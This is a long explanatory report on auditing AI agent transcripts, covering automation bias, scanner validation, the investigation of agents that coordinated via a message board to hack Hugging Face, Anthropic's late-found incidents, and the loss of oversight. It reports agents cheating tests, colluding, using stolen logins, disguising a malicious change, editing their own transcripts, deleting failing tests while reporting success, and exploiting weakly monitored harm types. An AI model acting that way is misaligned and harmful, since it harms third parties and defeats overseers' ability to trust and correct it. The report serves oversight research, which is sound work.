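Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook what it did not mark. A reviewer may believe a false flag or miss a harmful act because the software didn't flag it. Links to the transcript help reviewers catch false flags. Trials of AI-assisted capsule endoscopy provide some of the best measurements of the second error, missing what the software didn't flag.

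*Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues, 2026) compared reading with and without AI on 249 examinations from six Japanese hospitals. The software drew boxes around possible lesions. Two experienced doctors each read about half of the videos with the boxes and the other half without, so every video had one reading of each kind. A third doctor settled any disagreements.

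With the boxes, the doctors found 98.8% of the 1,550 lesions, compared with 86.4% without them. The average reading time fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes. The gain in detection was greatest for angioectasia, small clusters of widened blood vessels that are flat and easy to miss. Detection rose from 61% to 97% for these lesions.

The doctors did not simply trust the boxes. The software drew about 1,470 per video, and 63% of them did not mark a confirmed lesion, or more than one false box per second of reading. Yet 99.9% of the lesions the doctors recorded with AI help were real.

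The doctors using AI were far less successful at finding lesions the software had left unmarked. They watched each video from beginning to end and could record anything they saw, but they recorded no lesions without a box. They probably missed some unmarked lesions, because the doctors reading without AI found 18 lesions that they didn't. Some of the 18 may have had boxes that the reader dismissed. But the missed lesions were often partly hidden by bubbles or debris, or at the edge of the picture, which would have made them hard for the software to detect as well.

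This looks like automation bias, although two doctors and 18 lesions are not much evidence. The harm was also small compared with the benefit, since doctors with AI missed 18 lesions that their colleagues found, while doctors without AI missed 211.

Some lesions may have escaped both readings. The two doctors both found 1,321 lesions. If their chances of missing a lesion were independent, the number that both missed would be about

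$$\frac{18 \times 211}{1321} \approx 3$$

The true number is probably higher, because a lesion behind a bubble is hard to see with or without boxes. An auditor can make the same estimate by having two people review the same runs separately. That estimate will probably also be too low if some acts are hard for both reviewers to spot.

In the study by Park and colleagues, readers with AI saw only the 32% of pictures that the software had selected. These pictures showed 702 of the 860 lesions on the professors' list, so the readers could not find the other 158. The experts found 628 lesions on average, about nine in ten of those shown. The trainees found 457, more than twice as many as without AI, and took about ten hours to read all 20 videos instead of 27 hours. The selection was of little use for one patient with heavy bleeding, because the software selected 96% of that patient's pictures.

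Reading only the flagged parts saves much more time. Miyazono and colleagues cite four earlier trials in which doctors took two to six minutes per video with AI and 23 to 97 minutes without it. They explain that such studies often had doctors look only at the flagged parts. In one of these trials, the software found 88% of the high-risk lesions that doctors had found by ordinary reading.

Someone reviewing 13 million tokens, like Park and colleagues' readers, will never see most of what the software doesn't select. False flags also take longer to rule out. A doctor can dismiss a false box at a glance, but a reviewer may need ten minutes to establish that an agent had permission to delete a folder. A monitor for agents therefore has to raise far fewer false alarms than the endoscopy software did.

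Skimming the rest of a transcript with the flags still visible may not help much, if reviewers behave like the doctors in Miyazono and colleagues' study. It would probably be better to give a second reviewer a mix of flagged and unflagged passages without showing which ones the software flagged. If all the passages were unflagged, that reviewer would soon learn to expect no problems.

### Testing a scanner before relying on it

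Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a scanner to detect refusals after some agents did worse than expected at hacking exercises. They first read a few transcripts and saw that agents sometimes declined a step because it was "too dangerous". They then searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that used different words.

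They then defined four categories, from an honest attempt at the task to a persistent refusal, before asking a language model to sort the transcripts. Without definitions, one judge might count it as a refusal when an agent hesitates and then does the work, and another might not. Defining the categories first also matters. Pilditch and colleagues point out that analysts can choose among many judges, categories and ways of dividing up a transcript, and each choice may seem reasonable. If analysts keep adjusting these choices until an interesting result appears, the result may come from the adjustments.

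To test the scanner, a researcher labelled a set of transcripts by hand. On 400 samples, the scanner chose the correct category out of four 99% of the time. This check also showed that the definitions didn't cover some agents that had quietly abandoned a task and claimed it was unsolvable. The researchers added this behaviour to the indirect refusal category and ran the scanner again.

However, they tested the revised scanner on the same labelled set that had prompted the revision. This can make a scanner look better than it is, because the new definition was written to fit those cases. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend a final test on transcripts that weren't used to write the definitions. For questions people may reasonably disagree on, such as whether an agent misled its user, Dubois and colleagues recommend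 several human labellers. Ideally, none of the labellers should know what the scanner decided or what result the researchers hope for.

Kirgis and colleagues show how much careful checking can change a conclusion. They examined a test in which agents act as customer service staff for an airline. AI judges read the transcripts and proposed cases in which the official grade seemed wrong, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty, for example because the supposedly correct answer contradicted the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. In the transcripts, GPT-4 Turbo was also about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to let a customer talk it into breaking the airline's policy, although the two had similar scores.

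Kirgis and colleagues advise auditors who are looking for something rare and serious, such as a deleted database, to make the scanner sensitive enough to miss as few cases as possible, because a person can easily check each flag. This works only if there are few enough flags for a person to read.

To measure misses, the auditor also has to read some unflagged material. A random sample will seldom include a rare miss, but Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first. For instance, to find agents that cheated by looking up answers online, an auditor can flag every run with internet access and read those by hand. Suppose the narrow scanner missed two cheating runs among 10,000. A random sample of 300 would have about a 6% chance of including at least one. If only 300 runs used the internet, an auditor who read those would see both, but would still have to recognise the cheating.

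An auditor also has to repeat the test after switching the scanner to a different language model, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. The auditor can reuse the human labels, so the second test takes much less work than the first.

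## What happened when three investigators had to audit 1,300 long agent runs?

Researchers usually test monitors and scanners on labelled transcripts. In the summer of 2026, three investigators tried to work out without labels what had happened in about 1,300 long runs whose agents had been working together.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the incident. On 7 July, OpenAI started giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Many had impossible tasks, and while looking for ways to cheat, they discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message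 board. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject flags obtained that way, so they looked for ways to fool it. On 10 July, one agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents eventually took part in an attack on the company, mainly to learn more about the scoring. Early on 12 July, most of them stopped running, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th.

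### More text than three people could read

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chain of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. They also had a copy of the message board. Its 1.2 million entries made up only a little over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had cut most files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

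In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares the transcripts to about 10,000 novels. If all three investigators had read for twelve hours a day on all six days, at 238 words a minute, they would have read about four million tokens in total, which might be the length of a single transcript.

The investigators used AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, though people still had to decide whether to believe the results. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of usage for free, or roughly $300 per transcript. At first, the model's safety filters against hacking got in the way, so OpenAI had to switch them off for the investigation. By the last visit, the investigators could process up to 400 million tokens a minute, ten times as many as at the start.

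### How the AI analysts searched

The investigators ran twelve searches, or "sweeps", over all the transcripts. Each sweep looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or deleting messages. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts in sections. For each section, it picked out the entries that best showed the behaviour, explained what was happening and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

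An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest. It could go back to the transcripts, or start sub-agents to read one in full and answer questions about it. Finally, it reported how common the behaviour was and described the most notable examples. The investigators read these reports and checked some excerpts against the transcripts. They also read many messages and a few randomly chosen passages themselves.

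This worked best when a sweep produced only a few results. One sweep looked for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating. It found ten possible cases in about 1,300 transcripts, and three to six of them were real. None of those agents went on to alert anyone. False alarms did little harm because there were only ten excerpts to check, but the sweep could have missed other cases.

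For three of the twelve sweeps, including one on how the agents organised their teams, the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis. In total, the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, reading a thousand pages once takes about 35 hours, without checking anything. The pages were often hard to understand, and the most important findings often didn't stand out.

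Checking a claim against the original was slow too, because the agents wrote to one another in a kind of shorthand. The first real message on the board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The letters "zz" put it at the top of the list. The rest is a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible, because the target program discarded the faulty code's output before anything could use it. A reviewer would have to read much of that agent's transcript to learn this, so a link from a summary to the message would have been little help by itself.

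Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI output. The investigators tried to get the analysis agents to present their evidence clearly enough for a person to check. They checked the most important claims by hand, but had to take a good deal on trust.

### Missing data and invented differences

One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The investigators also had agents search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of the resulting claims were wrong, although the search did uncover some real conflicts between agents. The investigators' first sweep for deception missed that some of the audited agents had altered parts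 of their own transcripts.

The automatic sorting of messages also had problems. Some agents left small programs running that would send a message to the board when the scoring program examined their work. Search patterns written with AI help found 351 possible messages of this kind, but Wijk and colleagues expect most to be false alarms, since an agent could also have set off its own program by accident. A classifier based on a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, confused two kinds of cheating so often that the investigators merged them into one category.

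These are only the errors that somebody noticed. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them. But this much material would have taken a human researcher decades. Better instructions to the analysis agents helped somewhat.

The investigators could be more confident in the AI's work when they could test it against known answers. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, which made it hard to put the events in order. But agents sometimes learned the real time, for example by checking the date on the computer. An analysis agent wrote software that found these moments and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the software, the investigators hid known times one by one and compared them with its estimates. In about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8%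 of the estimates were within five minutes.

That test was easier than the real job because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually had a known one close by. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions, ten of which lay between known times. The estimates for those ten were off by at most a few minutes. Twenty actions is a small sample, but OpenAI's times did not depend on the software being tested.

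### The malicious change that sounded harmless

GPT-5.6 Sol often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, a subtler problem that worried Wijk and colleagues more.

In one run, an agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository. It titled the change as a draft for "CI diagnostics", meaning routine checks of the automatic testing system, and asked in a note that people not merge it. An analysis agent wrote up the episode without making clear that the first agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, which would have misled anyone who read only that account, even if every event in it was correct.

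The investigators then had another analysis agent review the case. This second agent suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because the agent under review had approval from "the board" and, as far as it knew, perhaps from the repository's owner too. The board consisted of the other agents taking part in the hacking. Albergotti compares this reasoning to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job.

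The second analyst made the account even milder instead of correcting the first one's mistakes. Both had read the same transcript, in which other agents' approval counted as permission. A person who knew that Hugging Face had agreed to none of this could see the problem at once. It might therefore help to give an AI analyst a list of who could authorise what before it reads the transcript, and to ask about the facts separately from the excuses. Asking whose login details the agent used and whether the description matched the change leaves less room for sympathy than asking how worrying the behaviour was.

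Lenient interpretations can also be correct. Another agent had considered a different way of loading its code because it would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that this meant less suspicious to an automatic filter for dangerous web addresses, not to a person. That may well be right, since the agents often reasoned about getting past automatic checks. But after seeing two overly lenient accounts, an investigator can't easily tell whether to trust a third.

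Wijk and colleagues also say they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by their analysts. GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were using one of the models they were investigating. They thought that reading transcripts full of agents helping one another might make an analyst more likely to side with those agents. They noticed no specific lies, but weren't confident they would have noticed them.

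This matters most for findings that something was absent or rare, which a person can't check by looking up a passage. The investigators reported that agents seemed to reason about deceiving humans only rarely and weakly, and OpenAI researchers had the same impression. But the investigators warned that their sweeps could have missed much clearer cases, especially if there were only a few.

A model from another company could have reread some transcripts as a partial check, although it might have shared some of the same blind spots. Planting a few invented cases of deception in the transcripts would have shown how many of them the analysts reported. But an analyst that could tell planted cases from real ones might report the planted ones and still hide the real ones.

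Greenblatt says several circumstances made this investigation easier than future ones may be. There was no strong reason to think the analysts would sabotage it, and the agents reasoned in ordinary language, weren't generally much more capable than people, and were fewer than those that might one day run whole companies. He thinks agents' ability to carry out large, unwanted projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand what the agents are doing. One incident can't establish such a trend, but the analysts struggled to explain the agents they studied despite being about as capable.

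### Measuring how much was missing

Even a perfect analyst can only find what is in the transcripts it receives. On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI then added about 200 more. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The investigators didn't know how many relevant runs this search had missed.

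The investigators could use the message board to estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered, because the board was a separate record of the same events. Every message came from an agent, and if that agent's transcript was in the set, it should include the command that posted the message. The investigators could therefore choose messages at random and measure the share they could trace to a transcript.

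On the second visit, an analysis agent took 100 random messages, excluding files, and looked for their authors in the set of about 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent could find who wrote only three of those, or 20%. The sample was tiny, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 48%, but it still suggested that more than half of the activity was missing from the set.

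OpenAI then searched for the same fifteen messages more thoroughly and found six of the authors. So the original search had missed half of the authors who were there to be found. If the share of activity in the set is $c$ and the search finds a share $t$ of the authors who are present, then on average

$$\text{share of messages traced} = c \times t$$

A low result can mean that the transcripts are missing or that the search is poor. OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of these. After allowing for authors the search had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%, which implies that the search finds about five out of six authors who are present.

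For the third visit, OpenAI chose transcripts in a much simpler way. It took every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July by the two models involved that mentioned the message board's location followed by "zz". This produced 1,196 transcripts, which together with the earlier ones made about 1,300. The investigators drew 100 new random messages and had an analysis agent search exhaustively for their authors:

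| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the command that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author, but not the command | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

The six messages in the middle row mostly came from periods that the transcripts didn't cover. Some transcripts ended before the agent had finished, and others lost a stretch when the system reset the agent's working environment. From these figures, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it. Based on the 93 messages alone, the 95% confidence interval for the share captured is about 86% to 97%.

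The test counts messages rather than agents, so it provides little evidence about agents that wrote hardly anything. If 100 agents had each posted one message, a random sample of 100 from the total of about 63,000 messages would have only about a 15% chance of including any of theirs. The test also can't detect communication elsewhere. The agents exchanged some files through other websites, although the investigators' sweeps suggested that this was a small part of the total.

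Going from 30% to 90% of the activity helped more than it might seem, because an investigator needs both agents' transcripts to follow a plan from one to the other. A random 30% of the activity would include both sides of an exchange only about 9% of the time, while a random 90% would include both 81% of the time. The first set wasn't random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they help explain why so much became clear so late. According to Greenblatt, the investigators learned only on the third visit how the agents had divided up their projects, and that one agent had organised much of the work. They understood many of these things properly only on the last day.

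Their account of the motive also differs from earlier ones. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already calculate the flags and mostly wanted information about the scoring program. A company that believed the earlier explanation might have just moved the solutions somewhere safer.

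### Who set the limits

OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Both were outside the investigators' scope, as were the causes of the behaviour in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation.

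Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, find the details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". They point out that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, the earliest in late May. Platformer complains that nobody outside the company knows what happened after the period the investigation covered. One commentator it quotes thinks the public evidence doesn't rule out that agents set up lasting hidden operations inside OpenAI, but doubts that they did.

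OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published findings. It allowed thirty of the more than one hundred quotations from the agents' reasoning in the investigators' private report, and withheld some figures. The investigators were allowed to say whether OpenAI had cut anything important to their conclusions, and they wrote that it hadn't, except where noted in the text.

Time was also short, as the original plan was for a single two-day visit. On 3 August, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps openly. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because collecting everything would have taken much longer. It provided the larger set only after the message test showed how much was missing.

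Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement. They say that OpenAI was very forthcoming, invited them while its own investigation was still under way, and gave them far more data than it had first planned. They took no payment apart from the free AI usage. They admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

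This is unusually frank, and it shows why a statement about redactions isn't enough to establish independence. An investigator who needs another invitation may soften a sentence before the company can object. Still, the investigators published findings that were very embarrassing for OpenAI, and without its cooperation there would have been no outside investigation. The limits on dates and questions seem more serious, because even a frank report on a six-day investigation can't show what happened in the weeks it didn't cover.

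### The access METR wants

METR had described what a fuller investigation would need on 28 July, one day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder summarises the proposal. Companies should keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The researchers should find out what happened, whether the agents would have done worse under other circumstances, and what in their training led to it. Six of the seven questions in the Hugging Face investigation closely resemble ones from this proposal, but the access fell well short of it:

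| Access METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | Transcripts covering about 30% of the relevant activity at first, and over 90% by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
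| AI searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that leave out parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

Access to the main model might have made the biggest difference. The investigators could read what an agent wrote when it joined the attack, but they couldn't test the same model in a similar situation without a message board, or with a solvable task. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is understandable for a model that had just taken part in a break-in, but a secure copy for investigators, cut off from the internet, would be a reasonable compromise.

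Leaving out parts of the training data to see what changes would probably be the most expensive step, because it requires training a model again. METR lists this step for especially thorough investigations. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was closer to a narrow one.

Auditors also need records. In an October post listed in its *Updates*, METR argues that developers should protect the tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure.

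For now, outsiders depend on what companies agree to. Testifying about the incident before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, METR's president said that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Three weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers disclose that Anthropic, another AI developer, could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators.

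## Which subtle failures and sabotage do these methods miss?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack knew that something had gone wrong before they opened any transcripts. Reviewers of ordinary runs usually don't know whether anything went wrong, and they can miss a failure for several different reasons. Separating these reasons is useful because a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

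### Seven reasons for a miss

An agent can spread harm over steps that each look normal, such as by splitting a forbidden payment into three smaller ones. Slow drift differs because the early steps are fine. An agent asked to speed up a program may tidy one file, rename things in the next, and 300 tool calls later be rewriting a part of the program that nobody mentioned.

If an agent leaves something undone, there is no tool call to look at. People who watched clips of the Frogger agent that avoided the river could not tell that its main problem was a jump it never made.

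Other damage looks like an honest mistake. A wrong figure in a report may come from carelessness or sandbagging, and the transcript can be the same in both cases. Similarly, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considered it, as Kirgis and colleagues point out.

The remaining causes are limitations of the record. A transcript may show that an agent sent an email but not what the recipient did about it. When several agents work together, each transcript contains only one side of the exchange. The record may also be incomplete or false. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack altered parts of their own transcripts, and Anthropic describes test cases in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

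In the table, (E) marks cells that rest on a measurement or a documented case. The others rest on reasoning.

| Cause of the miss | Slowed replay | Random samples | Selected moments | Fixed limits | AI monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm spread over normal-looking steps | Shows each step, not the total | Whole runs can show it, single moments can't | Miss it, as no step stands out | Miss it unless a limit covers the total (E) | Weaker on long transcripts (E) |
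| Something left undone | Has nothing to slow down | Only whole runs can show it | Miss it (E) | Catch it if a rule requires the step | Catch it if told what to expect |
| Damage that looks like a mistake | Can change the verdict without improving it (E) | Show how often, not why | Show the act, not the motive | Flag the act whatever the motive | Miss some sandbagging (E) |
| Slow drift from the task | Puts more time between instruction and act | Work well if many steps are affected | Miss it | Catch it if someone tracks the trend | Probably weaker the longer the run |
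| Effects outside the record | Can't show them | Can't show them | Show the last recorded step | Flag outside contact, not its effect (E) | Can only guess at them |
| Activity across several agents | Shows one agent at a time | Seldom include both sides | Miss cooperation if chosen agent by agent (E) | Miss it if each agent stays within its limits | Can find it given nearly all transcripts (E) |
| Incomplete or untrue records | Can't restore missing events | Can measure gaps against a second record (E) | Miss what the log lacks | Miss what the log lacks | Can believe false reasoning (E) |

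Only ten of the 35 cells are based on evidence, and for four of those ten the evidence comes from footage of people, from aircraft or from simple simulated agents. Nobody seems to have measured how well any of these methods catches slow drift.

### Four missing tests

Suppose a company has an agent speed up a program that calculates delivery dates. The project has 240 automatic tests, each of which checks the program's answer for a given input. After the agent's changes, 236 tests pass and four fail. The four failing tests all involve deliveries at the end of February. The agent deletes them, runs the rest, and reports that the program is faster and all tests pass. Both statements are literally true. The run has 400 tool calls, of which three matter: the test run with four failures, the deletion, and the test run with no failures.

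A reviewer who replays the run at half speed would see the agent delete tests and would have time to read that 236 tests passed. But a reviewer who has forgotten that there used to be 240 might not notice that the total has dropped.

A random sample of 50 tool calls has a one-in-eight chance of including the deletion and the same chance of including the final test run, which looks reassuring on its own. The chance of including all three calls is about one in 540. Reading whole runs works better. If agents drop tests in 2% of runs, a reviewer who reads 50 random runs has a 64% chance of reading at least one of those runs.

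Software that selects key moments would show the deletion if its rules cover changes to test files. If the rules cover only irreversible actions, the software may omit the deletion, because the project's version history still holds the old tests. The reviewer would then see some routine commands and the agent's report of success.

A limit of 100 deleted files a minute would not flag an agent that deleted four tests. A rule that the number of tests must not fall would flag it, and the reviewer would see "240 → 236", which is hard to misread. But the same rule would also flag any agent that removed tests for a feature that no longer exists.

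An AI monitor that reads the whole transcript would probably flag the run, link to the deletion and explain that the agent removed failing tests before reporting success. Agents can be open about cheating. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained its plan to cheat by skipping tests. But if the agent in this run had written that the four tests were out of date, the monitor might have accepted that explanation.

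The reviewer could also skip the transcript and run the original 240 tests on the finished program, which would take minutes and show that four of them fail.

It is still unclear how serious this is. The four tests may have been out of date, in which case the agent should have removed them and mentioned doing so. Anthropic (2025) defines sabotage risk to cover only actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes, and it excludes the related fault of writing a program to give the exact answers the tests expect.

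### Incidents that came to light late

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder, according to the company's account quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page had a tip form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled "someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

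Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the submission in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

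Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and similar cases as having had minimal real-world impact. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that the company's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, none of which went any further.

The tip went unnoticed during an unusually thorough series of reviews. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how, in August, the company used monitors to check recent tests for agents that had broken out of their closed environments or used gaps in them. By 9 September, it had searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed some. Anthropic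 reported no further incidents as severe as the four it already knew about.

It is unclear whether those transcripts included the July run. Even if they did, the scan could have passed over it, because the reviews were meant to find other problems. An agent that fills in a form on a website it was supposed to use has not broken out of anything, and a false tip is arguably less severe than a break-in. In either case, the clean result of the September scan was no evidence about false tips.

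Another incident was discovered late because the set of scanned transcripts was incomplete. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts for its July review, and the agent missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Staff found this group in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It contained a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

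The September scan found all four known break-ins again, but this is limited evidence that it would catch others. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like before it ran the scan.

The affected organisations were also slow to notice the activity. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests* reports that two of the three organisations in the July disclosure had not noticed it before Anthropic contacted them.

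Frequent misconduct is much easier to find. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Someone who read ten of the 43 runs, chosen at random, would have had a 93% chance of opening at least one of the nine.

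### When the written reasoning misleads

In July, Anthropic described its first three break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, and they regularly wrote that their targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

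The assessment changed because the researchers reread the transcripts and also ran two experiments. In the first, they restarted Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the second, they showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

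The same reasoning can mislead an AI monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought after a run. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

At least these agents left long, readable reasoning that researchers could later question. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loss of Oversight*, a report AISI published in May, that auditors can't count on this in future. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and other organisations, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse.

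Their main concern is the chain of thought, which they consider the most informative signal available to monitors today because current models do much of their complicated reasoning in ordinary text. A model with a different design might do more of it in internal states that nobody can read. Current agents also store their memories and send one another messages as text. Future agents may store memories as lists of numbers. They may also keep learning between sessions, so an investigator who wanted to rerun an incident might no longer have the model that caused it.

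If an agent's reasoning is no longer available, reviewers can still check its actions. Taylor and colleagues call this a minimum level of oversight that works where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Deleting four failing tests probably counts as obviously incriminating, but giving a deliberately poor answer doesn't, and METR's monitors caught less sandbagging without the chain of thought. Examining a model's internal activity may eventually reveal what its actions don't, but apart from simple probes, the techniques are not mature enough for wide use in safety-critical work.

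Any one of these changes may never happen, and the experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will become the norm. But UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. A company could test for this by hiding the chain of thought from its monitors every few months and measuring how many known cases the monitors still catch.

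### Accidents do not adapt to the reviewer

Most of the methods in use come from fields that look for errors, such as a tired flight crew forgetting the landing gear. Unlike that crew, an agent that intends to do damage might choose a moment when nobody will check.

Suppose a company's checks catch 98% of destructive commands, 95% of false test reports, 90% of leaked passwords and 40% of deliberately weak answers. If all four happen by accident equally often, the checks catch 81% of them. But an agent that wanted to cause harm and knew these figures would hand in weak answers, and the checks would catch 40%. In general, if $w_i$ is the share of accidents of type $i$ and $d_i$ is the detection rate for that type,

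$$D_{\text{accident}} = \sum_i w_i d_i, \qquad D_{\text{intent}} \ge \min_i d_i$$

The detection rate for accidents, $D_{\text{accident}}$, is an average over the types of harm. The detection rate for intended harm, $D_{\text{intent}}$, can fall as low as the rate for the type the checks catch least often, but only if the agent knows or guesses which type that is and that type serves its purpose.

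An agent that fails on purpose may also respond to a correction by moving to something the company doesn't check, just as it could exploit a predictable schedule of reviews. Accidental errors are different. When an airline adds a forgotten manoeuvre to its simulator training, crews don't look for another way to make the same mistake. A falling number of flags is therefore good news about accidents, but it could mean that sabotage has either stopped or moved to something the company doesn't check.

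So far, there is much more evidence of agents pursuing their tasks recklessly than of agents working against their users. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. METR had to create its examples of deliberate sabotage artificially. Published detection rates therefore come mostly from agents that were not trying to hide or were only playing the role of a saboteur.

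### How hard is it to hide something for a whole run?

A common reply is that hiding something for hours is difficult. The agent has to do the harmful work, do enough of the real work to seem normal, and keep its files, messages and final report consistent. If each step has an independent 1% chance of giving the agent away, the chance that it gets through 100 steps without a slip is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 500 steps, it is less than 1%.

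Some of the evidence supports this. Agents have explained their cheating in code comments and written down plans that a monitor could read. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages on their board. Jordan Taylor, the report's first author, personally considers current oversight "pretty decent", though "not great, not terrible".

But a slip matters only if someone notices it. The Hugging Face agents left an enormous trail, and OpenAI still missed several chances to spot it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site without trying to hide it, and its reasoning would still have got past a monitor. Anthropic's incident runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so their length alone didn't reveal them.

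Models also seem to take account of who is watching. UK AISI reports that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. When questioned after the incident, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

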